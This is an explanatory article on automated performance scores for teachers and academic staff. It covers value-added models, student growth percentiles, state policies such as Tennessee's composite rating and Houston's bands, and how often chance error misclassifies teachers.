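# Algorithmic evaluation of teachers and academic staff: fairness, bias and the limits of automated performance scores

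## What are automated scores of teachers and academics, and who uses them?

Algorithmic evaluation of teachers and academic staff rates people who teach or do research by a fixed formula. The formula converts data about a person's work, such as her pupils' test results or the number of times other researchers have cited her, into a number or a category. School districts, education ministries and universities use the result, usually alongside the judgement of a principal or a committee, when deciding on pay, promotion, contract renewal, dismissal or tenure (a permanent post with strong protection against dismissal). Researchers call this high-stakes use, to distinguish it from feedback that only the teacher sees.

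Most of the formulas in use are ordinary statistics, and the best known was published by 1994. Language models, which can read and score a lesson transcript or a research paper, are a recent addition.

### Where the scores come from

The most disputed scores are based on pupils' test results. A value-added score estimates a teacher's effect on her pupils' results by comparing them with the results predicted from earlier tests. A student growth percentile is a pupil's rank among pupils with similar past scores, and the teacher's growth score is the mean or median of her pupils' percentiles. *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) surveys the methods that American states use and finds that some states rate teachers with them, while others judge whole schools or identify pupils who need help. Scores for individual teachers inform decisions on tenure, bonuses and dismissal.

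To produce an observation rating, someone (usually the principal or a deputy) sits in on a lesson and marks it against a written rubric. A formula then converts the marks into numbers and weights them. Observation is the most widespread source of teacher scores in American schools. In 2022 only six states and the District of Columbia did not require it, according to *State of the States 2022* (2022) by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research and policy organisation that favours stricter evaluation and keeps the standard count of state rules. Observation ratings are used for the same decisions as test scores, and principals also use them for coaching.

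The most common measure of teaching in universities is the student evaluation of teaching, a questionnaire in which students rate a course and its lecturer. Committees consider the average ratings when deciding on tenure and promotion, and departments do the same before renewing a temporary lecturer's contract. Some school systems also survey pupils, but the practice is shrinking. NCTQ found that three fewer states required or explicitly allowed pupil surveys in 2022 than in 2019.

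Scores for research are based on publications and citations. Any number computed from these is called a bibliometric indicator. The h-index, for instance, is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. These indicators inform decisions about hiring, promotion and grants.

A language-model rater scores teaching or research from text, audio or video. It can imitate a classroom observer applying a rubric or a reviewer assessing a manuscript, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers have intended the classroom versions mainly to give teachers private feedback.

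The weight a score carries in a university career varies widely by country. In 2012 Italy began requiring candidates for associate and full professorships to hold a national qualification, and in the sciences the thresholds covered three bibliometric indicators: articles, citations and the h-index. A committee still judged each candidate's work, but the indicators affected who had a realistic chance. Chinese universities for years tied promotion and cash bonuses to the number of papers a researcher published in journals listed in the Science Citation Index. In February 2020, two ministries told them to stop using such counts as a direct basis for appointment and promotion. The United States has no national rule, and its universities commonly let tenure committees decide how much weight to give a candidate's student evaluation averages and publication record.

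### Four terms

Arguments about these scores turn on a few words that everyday speech blurs together.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between the people scored rather than chance. If a teacher works equally well two years running but drops from the top fifth to the middle because several pupils were ill on test day, her score is unreliable.

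Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A score that rises when a teacher drills her class in the exam's format partly measures drilling. A reliable score is not necessarily valid. A teacher's height, for example, can be measured very consistently, but it does not measure how well she teaches.

Group bias is a systematic difference in scores between groups whose true performance is the same. For example, the questionnaire scores would have group bias if students gave women lower marks than men for equally good lecturing.

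A proxy is something measurable used in place of something that cannot be measured. For example, pupils' gains on a spring mathematics test are a proxy for what their teacher taught them over the year.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More data, from extra years or extra observers, will average out much of the random error. It won't reduce a bias that always runs in the same direction, and it may make matters worse because the biased score will look more precise.

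### The rise and retreat of the American mandates

Rating individual teachers by their pupils' results is a recent and largely American practice. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023) traces the idea to two bodies of research. One found that teachers were the most important in-school factor in pupils' results, but that the attributes districts paid for, such as degrees and long service, had little connection with those results. The other showed that existing evaluations rated almost all teachers as satisfactory. Meanwhile, the statistician William Sanders had developed a value-added method that used pupils' earlier scores to allow for their circumstances. Policymakers saw it as a fair way to tell teachers apart.

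In 2009, Congress put $4.35 billion for education reform into the economic stimulus, and the federal government made states compete for it in a programme called Race to the Top. A state's plan for evaluating teachers and principals was the most important part of its application. No Child Left Behind, the main federal education law of the time, required every pupil to reach grade level by 2014, which no state was going to achieve. From 2011, as Education Week (2017) recounts, the Department of Education also offered relief from the law's requirements to states that agreed to link teacher evaluation to pupils' achievement, and most states accepted.

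In 2009, 15 US states linked teacher evaluations to student test scores. By November 2015, 42 states and the District of Columbia did, according to the National Council on Teacher Quality analysis reported in Education Week's *Most States Link Evaluations to Student Test Scores* (2015). In 16 states student growth was the key factor in the rating, and in 28 an "ineffective" rating made a teacher eligible for dismissal.

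These figures are counts of official policies, which states put into practice at very different speeds. "Growth" can mean a value-added score, but it can also mean results on a district's own test, or a target that a school sets for a class at the start of the year. Even in 2015, by NCTQ's count, only 37 states required or expressly allowed data from their statewide tests in evaluations, and by 2022 the number had fallen to 23.

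NCTQ thought in 2015 that test-based evaluation had gained a "strong foothold" in state policy. A month later Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which removed the federal requirements and let states decide how to grade their teachers (Will, 2016). The number of states requiring test-based evaluation, counting the District of Columbia, fell from 43 to 34 by 2019. THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* reports that ten states and the District dropped the requirement, while Alabama and Texas adopted it. Indiana, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oregon dropped it over the next three years, which brought the total to 30.

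People disagree about why the retreat came so fast. NCTQ's president, Kate Walsh, blamed "buyer's remorse" after half-hearted work by school districts. A 2026 working paper, *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, also faults implementation more than design, pointing to a few cities where evaluation raised achievement while 44 state systems showed little or no gain. *The sizzle and fizzle* argues that the research could never have supported so large a policy, because the measures were unreliable and biased and the policy's backers ignored research that pointed to problems. The disagreement matters because bad implementation, unlike a bad measure, is a reason to try again.

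Large states have continued to drop the requirement that teacher evaluations include pupil performance. New York changed its law in June 2024. Districts there now negotiate their evaluation plans with the local union and need not include it, though the law allows an eight-year transition, according to *Summary of Provisions of Chapter 143 of the Laws of 2024*, a guide from the state teachers' union, NYSUT. Illinois followed in 2025. Its bill passed the state House by 92 votes to 21 with the support of both teachers' unions and school management groups, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* (2025). Colorado kept its requirement but cut the weight of pupil growth from 50 to 30 percent of the rating.

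That leaves about 28 states with a mandate. NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?*, last updated in November 2022, lists 30. A later summary, NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation*, counts 21 states and the District of Columbia without a requirement, which leaves 29 states with one. New York's repeal would account for the difference, although NCTQ does not name the state. Subtracting Illinois gives 28, provided that no other state has changed its policy. Even then, the count is uncertain because NCTQ lists Texas as having a requirement, while Tennessee's education department describes pupil growth in Texas as an optional source of evidence.

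Districts can also continue the practice after a state mandate ends. Illinois districts may still include pupil growth in their evaluation plans, according to the law firm Franczek's *Illinois Has Eliminated The School Code's Mandate That Teacher And Principal Evaluations*. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the validity evidence surrounding the use of value-added models*, found that few local education agencies had given up value-added models, although the 2015 law allowed them to. The number of teachers with such a score may therefore have fallen much less than the number of states that require one.

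### Tennessee's composite rating

Tennessee, where Sanders worked, never stopped using such scores. It won about $500 million from Race to the Top, launched its present system in 2011 and still rates most teachers every year on a scale from 1 ("significantly below expectations") to 5 ("significantly above expectations"). The overall level is a composite rating, which combines several weighted measures. The weights below come from the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (January 2026).

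| Component | Teacher with her own growth score | Teacher without one |
|---|---|---|
| Observation rating | 40% | 70% |
| Pupil growth | 35% | 15% |
| Pupil achievement | 25% | 15% |

If a teacher's subject has a state test, the growth component of her rating is her own value-added score. A teacher without an individual score receives a growth figure for the whole school or district, so this component depends on pupils she may never have met. For the achievement component, the teacher chooses a measure from an approved list in consultation with her evaluator.

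Several rules can then change the rating, nearly always upwards. Under Tennessee's "4/5 trump rule", which districts may adopt, a teacher whose individual value-added score is at level 4 or 5 may use it as her entire rating if that gives a better result. In the department's example, a teacher whose composite would have been 3.5 receives a 4 instead. Under another rule, a teacher with a growth score of 3 or more may use it in place of her achievement measure, again only if it helps, and growth then makes up 60 percent of her rating. A low growth score never replaces other measures in this way. A teacher can therefore gain more from a lucky year than she loses from an unlucky one, but only if she has an individual score.

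To earn tenure, a teacher must reach level 4 or 5 overall in each of the last two years of a five-year probation, with exceptions for cases such as extended leave. State rules make evaluation scores a factor in promotion, retention, dismissal and pay, though no district has to use state test data as the sole factor. In 2024–25, 38 districts based teachers' pay partly on performance, and 23 of those used the overall rating as a criterion for a bonus.

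In 2024 more than three quarters of Tennessee's teachers received an overall rating of 4 or 5, but 39 percent received one of those scores for individual growth. The department describes growth as the objective metric and the higher-scoring metrics as more subjective. Principals may well be too lenient, since the average mark on the state's main observation rubric was 4.07 out of 5. The one-way substitution rules inflate the overall rating further. Some of the gap also comes from how the two scales work. Every teacher could in principle meet a rubric's standard, but value-added models typically compare each teacher with the average of her peers, and most teachers cannot be well above average. Scores also depend on how growth is measured. The 2,644 teachers whose growth Tennessee scored on portfolios instead of tests averaged 4.64.

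The two measures of good teaching are also only loosely related. Their correlation under the main rubric is 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The department calls this "somewhat strong", which is generous, since differences in one score account for only about 9 percent (0.30 squared) of the differences in the other. Chance errors in both would weaken the correlation even if each measured something real, so the low figure does not show which one to distrust.

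The weights used in the overall score can determine whether new teachers get tenure. Among Tennessee-trained teachers in their first three years, about 62 percent reached level 4 or 5 overall in 2024, but fewer than 25 percent did so on growth. If Tennessee based tenure on the growth score alone, most of the new teachers now on track for tenure would not be.

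## How is a value-added score calculated?

To calculate a value-added score, analysts first use each pupil's earlier test results, and sometimes facts about her background, to predict how she would do this year with an average teacher. They subtract that prediction from her actual result and average the differences over all the teacher's pupils. Finally, they adjust the average towards zero, by more when the teacher has few pupils, because a small class can easily do well or badly by luck.

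### The four steps

Analysts usually begin by rescaling test scores so that the state average in each grade and subject is 0 and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A pupil at +1 has outscored about 84 percent of pupils in her grade.

They then fit a regression, an equation whose weights they choose so that it predicts this year's scores as closely as possible. A bare version is:

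y = a + b·p + c·x + v + e

Here y is a pupil's score this year, p is her score last year, and x is a characteristic such as family poverty (1 if she is poor, 0 if not). Three numbers are the same for every pupil: the starting level a, the weight b on last year's score, and the difference c that the characteristic makes. The teacher's effect, v, is the same for all of the teacher's pupils, and e is everything else that affected the pupil's score, including luck on the day.

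Models in use combine several earlier scores and pupil characteristics, each with its own weight. The South Carolina Department of Education's *South Carolina Teacher Value-Added Technical Report* (2025) describes one in full. The model uses up to two years of results in both mathematics and English, the pupil's poverty, language status, disability, race and sex, and class averages for last year's scores and for these characteristics. In fourth-grade mathematics, the weight on last year's mathematics score is 0.787, so a pupil who scored one unit higher in third grade is predicted to score about 0.79 higher in fourth. The state's analysts estimate the weights by comparing pupils in the same classroom, so that differences between teachers don't affect them.

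The second step is to subtract each pupil's predicted score from their actual score. A pupil who was predicted to score 0.40 and scores 0.60 contributes a difference of +0.20. That difference contains both the teacher's effect v and the pupil's own luck e, which nobody can separate for a single child.

The third step is to average the pupils' differences over the class, which partly separates the teacher's effect from luck. The teacher's effect is in every pupil's difference, while good and bad luck tend to cancel out. We call this average D.

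The last step is shrinkage, which multiplies D by its reliability:

s = σ / √n

r = τ² / (τ² + s²)

shrunken score = r × D

Here, n is the number of pupils and σ is the standard deviation of the pupil-level differences within a class. Together they give the standard error s, which is the typical size of the chance error in D. The symbol τ is the standard deviation of true effects across teachers. The reliability r ranges from 0, when D is pure noise, to 1, when D contains no noise.

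Nobody can observe true teacher effects, so analysts also have to estimate their standard deviation, τ. In South Carolina, they take the variance of the raw scores (the square of their standard deviation) and subtract the part that chance would produce. For fourth-grade mathematics, that is 0.058 minus 0.010, or 0.048, and its square root gives a τ of about 0.22.

Suppose a teacher's 25 pupils beat their predictions by 0.15 on average, the pupil-level differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, and true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.5 / √25, or 0.10. The reliability is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²), or about 0.69, so the shrunken score is 0.69 × 0.15, or about 0.10. An effect of that size would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. These figures are close to South Carolina's fourth-grade English results, where the standard deviation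 of true teacher effects is 0.14, the typical standard error is 0.10 and the reliability is 0.65.

Shrinkage pulls teachers' scores toward the average to correct for small classes. Without it, teachers with few pupils would be overrepresented at both the top and bottom of any ranking, because their averages vary more by chance. Shrinkage reduces the effect of one unlucky small class on a teacher's score, but it also makes both brilliant and poor teachers with ten pupils look nearly average.

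### Houston's five bands

The Houston school district, which used value-added scores in dismissals in the early 2010s, did not rate teachers by the size of the score. It used the score divided by its standard error, a ratio it called the Teacher Gain Index. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), from a case that Houston's teachers brought, gives the bands:

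| Ratio of score to standard error | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The teacher in the example has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.10, or 1.5, so she is rated "above". If she had 75 pupils and nothing else changed, they would still beat their predictions by 0.15, but the standard error would fall to 0.058 and the ratio would rise to 2.6, so she would be rated "well above". With only ten pupils, she would not be rated "above".

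| Pupils | Mean difference | Standard error | Reliability | Shrunken score | Ratio | Houston rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.9 | No detectable difference |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.5 | Above |
| 75 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.6 | Well above |

The ratios in the table use the raw mean. Houston's supplier, the software company SAS, first shrinks a teacher's score and then divides it by the slightly smaller standard error of the shrunken score. That would lower the ratios for 25 and 75 pupils to about 1.2 and 2.4 without changing either label.

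The label therefore depends partly on how much data the district has, and a teacher with a lower score can get a better rating than one with a higher score. Suppose one teacher's 12 pupils beat their predictions by 0.25 and another's 75 pupils beat theirs by 0.13. The teacher with 12 pupils has the higher score even after shrinkage (0.13 against 0.11), but the other teacher gets the better rating because her ratio is 2.3 rather than 1.7. Similarly, a slightly weak teacher with many pupils can be rated "well below" while a much weaker one with a small class is not.

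Tennessee uses the same cut-offs for its five growth levels, and its rules for combining scores show the effect. In a worked example, SAS (2023) describes a teacher with yearly ratios of 2.08, 2.79 and 2.46. Her three-year ratio is higher, at 4.23, because three good years are stronger evidence than one. The ratio measures how sure anyone can be that a teacher differs from average, but the names of the levels suggest that it measures how effective the teacher is. SAS's *Teaching Effectiveness* (2026), a report on Tennessee's 2025 results, calls Level 5 "Most Effective", although the definition beside it refers to "significant evidence". A district that wants to avoid dismissing people by mistake has good reason to consider certainty, but one that wants to give bonuses to its best teachers should use the shrunken score.

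The 2025 results show that chance variation in pupils' test scores doesn't fully explain the differences in ratings. Of about 13,000 statewide ratings for elementary teachers, 17 percent were at level 5 and 19 percent at level 1. If classes differed only by chance, about 2 percent would be at each of those levels. The results don't show whether the teachers caused the differences, or how often an individual teacher is placed at the wrong level.

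### What the simple version leaves out

The standard error in the example is calculated as if chance affected each pupil independently. But some chance events affect the whole class at once, such as a flu outbreak in test week or one very disruptive child. Averaging over more pupils in the class does not remove these shared effects, so they remain in the teacher's score and the standard error understates the uncertainty. South Carolina's published reliabilities, 0.82 to 0.90 in mathematics and 0.62 to 0.71 in English, overstate how much of a score reflects lasting differences between teachers, because they come from one year's data and count only pupil-level noise.

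Earlier test scores also contain luck, and this error does not cancel out. Sanders, who created the model Tennessee uses, warns in *Comparisons Among Various Educational Assessment Value-Added Models* that the error can severely bias models that adjust for an earlier score. Noise makes last year's scores less predictive than students' actual knowledge, so the regression gives those scores too little weight. Predictions are then too low for strong classes and too high for weak ones, which inflates the value-added scores of teachers with high-achieving students. South Carolina corrects for this by assuming that its tests have a reliability of 0.94.

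Subtracting last year's score from this year's would avoid the regression, but Sanders also objects to that method. If high scorers tend to gain fewer points on a particular pair of tests, their teachers get lower scores.

The basic equation also omits the effect of last year's teacher, which may still be helping or holding back the class. It assumes that two pupils with the same earlier scores and the same recorded characteristics would do equally well with the same teacher. If a principal assigns the children with difficult home lives to one trusted teacher, and the data do not record those difficulties, her score will be lower as a result.

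### How EVAAS differs

The best-known commercial system is SAS's Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which grew out of Sanders's work in Tennessee. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Methodology, Research & Statewide Data* lists Florida, North Carolina, Ohio and Texas among the other states that use EVAAS for statewide reporting, though some of that reporting covers only schools or districts. SAS publishes the equations but kept secret the program that produced Houston's scores.

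For tests that pupils take every year, EVAAS uses what SAS calls a multivariate response model. It does not predict this year's score from last year's. It treats all of a pupil's scores, in every subject and year on record, as outcomes to explain together. For one pupil's fifth-grade mathematics score, the equation in outline is:

score = state average for the grade, subject and year + third-grade teacher's effect + fourth-grade teacher's effect + fifth-grade teacher's effect + the pupil's own deviation

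Earlier results enter the model through the last term. The model estimates how closely a pupil's deviations from the average correlate across years and subjects. If a girl has scored well above average every year in both reading and mathematics, her high fifth-grade score is predictable and does little to raise her fifth-grade teacher's value-added score.

SAS calls the model "layered" because the effects of earlier teachers stay in the equation, so a fifth-grade teacher isn't credited with what an excellent fourth-grade colleague achieved. In SAS's worked example, though, an earlier teacher's effect carries over into later years undiminished. If the benefit of good teaching actually fades, the fading counts against whoever teaches the class next. Teachers who follow an excellent colleague would then score lower, and those who follow a weak one would score higher.

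*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) states that the model assumes test scores fully capture a teacher's effectiveness and a pupil's score depends only on the effects of her present and past teachers. The second description slightly overstates the restriction, because the pupil's own deviation can carry a lasting advantage or disadvantage from year to year. But the model still counts a change that affects a whole class during the year as part of the teacher's effect, just as the simple model does.

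The results are on a scale of normal curve equivalents, which resembles percentiles but has equal steps, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21. A group that starts and finishes at 35 has a gain of zero, which SAS calls expected growth. Those pupils have learned a year's worth of material and kept their place relative to other pupils in the state. Because SAS resets the standard using each year's results, roughly half of all teachers score below zero every year, and no score would change if every teacher in the state improved by the same amount.

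EVAAS shrinks teachers' scores much as the simple method does. In a 2016 white paper, SAS says it assumes each teacher is average "until the weight of evidence pulls him or her above or below that average". For tests that pupils do not take every year, such as high-school algebra or biology, SAS uses a second model similar to the four steps above. It predicts each pupil's score from at least three earlier scores, in any subject, and then estimates and shrinks the teachers' effects.

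### Student growth percentiles

The growth percentile method ranks a pupil among others with similar past scores. It uses quantile regression to estimate 99 lines, whereas ordinary regression estimates one. Among pupils with a given score history, half score below the 50th line, 90 percent score below the 90th, and so on. A pupil whose score lies just above the 62nd line has a growth percentile of 62.

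The Center for Assessment (2021) invented the percentile measure, publishes its method, and has worked with more than two dozen states on it. The percentile shows how a pupil did relative to others, but not why. States that attribute the median percentile of a teacher's pupils to the teacher are adding their own claim about the cause.

Assuming a bell-shaped spread, the typical pupil in the earlier example beats her prediction by 0.3 of the pupil-level standard deviation, which gives the teacher a median growth percentile of about 62. The result would be the same with 25 pupils or 75, because the basic method does not shrink scores or divide them by a standard error. This removes the odd dependence on class size, but also the warning that a small class gives an imprecise score. With 25 pupils, the standard error of the median is about 10 points, so a teacher at 62 is hard to tell from one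 at 50. Some states use the mean of the percentiles instead, which cuts the error to about 6 points.

Critics led by Stephen Sireci listed six reasons to abandon growth percentiles, and the Center for Assessment replied that the list rests on misunderstandings and basic errors. The arithmetic above justifies concern about precision, at least for a single class. Growth percentiles also normally account only for past scores, so they don't adjust for students' poverty, which is a disputed choice.

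Texas reports a similar-looking number from a SAS value-added model. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM*, it is the percentage of a teacher's pupils who met or exceeded expected growth. In the example, about 62 percent of the pupils would beat their predictions. This percentage is easy to explain, but a pupil who barely meets expected growth counts as much as one who far exceeds it.

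### Choices that raise or lower a teacher's score

People have to decide what goes into a value-added model. In Florida, a committee of 27 teachers, administrators, parents and others looked at eight types of model and chose which pupil characteristics to take into account, according to the Florida Department of Education. Each choice raises some teachers' scores and lowers others', because every score is relative to the average.

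The most contested choice is whether to control for poverty, as South Carolina does. In its fourth-grade mathematics model, being poor lowers a pupil's predicted score by 0.067, and moving from a class with no poor pupils to one with only poor pupils lowers it by a further 0.116. The predictions for two such classes with the same earlier scores therefore differ by 0.18, not much less than the standard deviation of teacher effects in that grade. Without these controls, value-added scores would fall considerably for teachers in the poorest schools and rise for those in the richest. In eighth grade, the two weights add up to less than 0.06, so the choice matters much less.

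Tennessee makes no such adjustment. SAS argues that each pupil serves as her own control, because if poverty has held her back for years, her earlier scores already reflect it. It adds that the state thereby avoids setting lower expectations for some groups. This is a serious point, since South Carolina's model predicts slightly lower fourth-grade scores for Black pupils than for white pupils with the same earlier results. But the South Carolina figures are also evidence against the claim that earlier scores fully account for pupils' backgrounds. In seventh grade, with two years of earlier results in the model, the two poverty weights still come to 0.14. EVAAS uses longer histories and may account for background better, and SAS reports that its scores typically have very low correlations with pupil characteristics.

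The class-average weight has two possible explanations. Classes full of poor children may learn less because of conditions that no teacher controls, or because their schools struggle to recruit good teachers. In the second case, the adjustment hides a real shortage from the state and excuses weak teaching. The regression removes the difference either way. South Carolina's value-added scores have almost no correlation with poverty, but according to the state's own report, this is expected from a model that controls for poverty, so the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

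Controlling for language status does not always help teachers of English learners. In South Carolina's fourth grade, English learners scored 0.055 higher in mathematics than otherwise similar pupils, so including language status raises their predicted scores and makes it slightly harder for their teachers to do well.

The calculation also has to account for pupils who have more than one teacher. South Carolina weights each pupil by the share of instruction the teacher provides. If a teacher provides 75 percent of the instruction for 12 pupils and all of it for another 6, the groups count as 9 and 6 pupils in her average. This works when teachers have different combinations of classes, but two teachers who share a single group and teach no one else get the same score however they divide the work, so the weaker one benefits from the stronger one's teaching.

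Value-added systems differ in how they treat pupils with missing scores. South Carolina leaves out pupils who lack results from the previous year in either subject or who did not move up a grade on schedule. If a teacher's pupils often change schools, her score is therefore based only on the more settled ones. Leaving out the others raises her score if they would have made poor progress. SAS's model, EVAAS, can use incomplete records. SAS illustrates why this matters with ten invented pupils whose true average gain is 5.8 points. When two of the earlier scores are missing, averaging the remaining gains gives 6.9, while subtracting the average earlier score from the average current one gives 4.6. EVAAS recovers 5.8, though such a small, invented example can't show how well it works in general.

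Tennessee also counts a pupil on a traditional school schedule towards a teacher's score only if the pupil was present for at least 150 days, according to the state's Department of Education. This keeps teachers from being judged on pupils they barely taught. It also means that when a struggling pupil joins a class in November, the teacher's score won't reflect that pupil's progress, however much the pupil improves.

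A value-added score can be calculated only for teachers whose pupils take suitable tests. Districts need a substitute for the others, such as many teachers of art, music or the youngest children. Tennessee requires districts to offer at least one alternative, such as a portfolio of pupils' work, and allows them to use reading-screening tests for teachers up to second grade. According to *Selection of Student Growth Measures* (2024), a guide for Tennessee schools, teachers who still have no score of their own can choose which school-wide or district-wide result counts for them. The most common choice in 2023–24 was a general composite of the state tests.

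An art teacher in a school with rising mathematics results therefore gains from her colleagues' work, while an equally good art teacher in a struggling school loses. School size strengthens this effect, because a school has far more pupils than a class and EVAAS does not shrink school scores from its multivariate model as it does teachers' scores. On the simple formula, 400 pupils who beat their predictions by an average of only 0.05 produce a ratio of 2, enough for level 5. A mathematics teacher with 25 pupils and the same average would have a ratio of 0.5 and be placed at level 3. The art teacher's growth score can be more extreme than the mathematics teacher's, although she has much less influence over it. Tennessee reduces the effect by giving school-wide growth less than half the weight of a teacher's own score.

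## How often does a value-added score put a teacher in the wrong category?

The best-known estimate is that a system comparing teachers with the average misclassifies them about 35 percent of the time with one year of data and about 25 percent with three. Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, calculated these rates from formulas because nobody can observe a teacher's true effect and count the mistakes directly. The rates cover only chance error, not bias that runs in the same direction every year.

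### Where the chance error comes from

Small classes are the most obvious source of error. In *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) studied mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts. Scores based on fewer than five pupils had average standard errors of 0.46 to 0.92 standard deviations of pupils' test scores. In most studies, the standard deviation of teacher effects is only 0.10 to 0.30 on the same scale, so a score based on so few pupils is mostly luck. The researchers therefore left out teachers with fewer than 15 pupils in a year.

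Tests also add noise, because a pupil may guess well, sleep badly or happen to get questions on topics her teacher dwelt on. Some pupils' results contain more of this noise than others'. Stacy, Guarino and colleagues (2012) found in *Does the Precision and Stability of Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Performance Depend* that the stability of a one-year score can depend on the kinds of pupils a teacher has, so two equally good teachers may run different risks of a wrong rating.

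Class-wide luck, such as flu in test week, averages out only over further classes, usually in further years.

McCaffrey and colleagues split the variation in Florida's scores into parts. Pupil-level noise accounted for 30 to 60 percent. Of the rest, about half in elementary schools and 70 percent in middle schools reflected differences between teachers that lasted from year to year. The remainder was temporary variation, some from classroom luck and some probably from real change in how well a person taught, and the two can't be separated in these data. Teachers' experience, degrees and recent training explained less than 1 percent of this temporary variation in elementary schools and 2 to 7 percent in middle schools.

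Whether a score that reflects a real but temporary change in teaching counts as an error depends on the decision. A teacher who taught badly for a year because she was ill may not have earned that year's bonus, but a tenure committee wants to know how she will teach over the next twenty years.

### How much scores change from year to year

In Florida, teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary school and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle school. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year stayed there the next, and about a tenth dropped to the bottom fifth. Movement up from the bottom fifth was similar. If scores were random, both shares would be a fifth, so one year's score does give some information about the next.

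Later estimates are similar. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) found correlations of 0.44 to 0.59 in mathematics and 0.21 to 0.50 in English for elementary teachers in New York City.

Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, think critics make too much of these figures. Luck affects each year's score, so a teacher's scores from two years would correlate weakly even if each measured her performance fairly well. In their view, a better test is how closely one year's score correlates with her performance over a career. Among teachers in several urban districts with at least six years of scores, that correlation was 0.5 to 0.8.

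The two sets of figures are compatible. If luck is independent from year to year, a year-to-year correlation of r implies a correlation of √r between one year's score and the teacher's lasting effect. Year-to-year correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 therefore imply correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 with the lasting effect. Kane and Staiger are right that the career figure matters more for tenure, but it describes the same scores, with the same errors.

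### What happens to average teachers at a cut-off

A district that uses scores to find weak teachers can flag a teacher who is really average or miss one who is really well below average. Moving the cut-off reduces one mistake and increases the other. When the district sets the cut-off so that both mistakes are equally likely, Schochet and Chiang's error rate for each is 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three. These rates are for upper elementary teachers judged on their pupils' yearly gains. The improvement is about what tripling the data should produce, since that divides the standard error by √3. Across all teachers, the error rates are lower, about 20 percent with one year of data and 10 percent with three, because many teachers are so far from the cut-off that chance rarely moves their scores across it.

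Houston assigns teachers to bands by dividing each teacher's score by its standard error. If chance error follows a bell curve and the standard error measures it correctly, about two-thirds of 1,000 teachers whose true effect is exactly average will get the right label, "no detectable difference". About 159 will have a ratio below −1, including 23 below −2, who will be placed in the "well below" band. The same numbers will have ratios above 1 and above 2 by chance.

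These figures depend on how analysts calculate the ratio. SAS's shrinkage makes it more conservative, while leaving class-wide luck out of the standard error makes it less so. The table shows both cases. It assumes a class of 25, a reliability of 0.69 for the shrunken score, and class-wide luck that varies as much as pupil-level luck.

| Average teachers out of 1,000 | Ratio below −1 | Ratio below −2 |
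|---|---|---|
| Raw score, pupil-level luck only | 159 | 23 |
| Shrunken score, pupil-level luck only | 115 | 8 |
| Raw score, with class-wide luck that the standard error omits | 240 | 79 |

According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Houston's school board defined teachers in the lowest band, with a ratio of −2 or lower, as ineffective and monitored how many of them the district "exited". The share exited rose from 20.3 percent to 25.0 percent over three school years. At the later rate, the district would have exited about 6 of the 23 average teachers who fell into that band by chance.

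A cut-off of −2 wrongly flags fewer average teachers than one of −1, but it misses more weak ones. A teacher whose true effect is −0.15 is one standard deviation below average if true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 25 pupils and a standard error of 0.10, her raw ratio will fall below −1 in 69 percent of years but below −2 in 31 percent.

The share of bottom-band teachers who are there by mistake depends on how many weak teachers there are, so it can't be worked out from the example alone. In Tennessee, which uses the same cut-offs, 19 percent of elementary ratings in 2025 were at the lowest level. If half of all teachers are truly average or better, and pupil-level luck pushes at most 2.3 percent of that half below −2, these misplaced teachers make up no more than about 6 percent of the lowest level. With class-wide luck as large as in the table, the limit rises to about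 21 percent.

### What extra years of data gain and cost

Under Houston's rule, three years of data would not reduce the 23, because the cut-offs are multiples of the standard error and shrink as it does. The extra data would help find weak teachers. With 75 pupils over three years, the teacher at −0.15 falls into the "well below" band 73 percent of the time instead of 31 percent.

Extra years also make rankings more dependable. The table gives average reliabilities for Florida's scores, which McCaffrey and colleagues call stability.

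| Years averaged | Elementary teachers | Middle school teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Each added year helps less than the one before. By the same arithmetic, five years would bring an elementary teacher's score to about 0.67.

Waiting for several years of scores has serious drawbacks, above all with new teachers. A district that requires three years of scores can't use them to identify a weak new teacher until she has taught three classes. Averaging also lowers a teacher's score for early mistakes even after she has improved. If a new teacher's true effect is −0.20 in her first year, 0 in her second and 0.10 in her third, her three-year average is −0.03, although she is now better than most of her colleagues.

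### Changing the model or the test

Researchers who have run several models on the same teachers report correlations of 0.4 to 0.95 between the scores. Once a model includes earlier test results, the choice of other pupil characteristics usually changes rankings only modestly. Comparing teachers only with colleagues in their own school changes rankings more and can make scores less stable. In a San Diego study that McCaffrey and colleagues describe, 43 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth stayed there the next year under a model that did not limit comparisons to the same school. The figure was 30 percent under a model that did so and also allowed for fixed differences between pupils.

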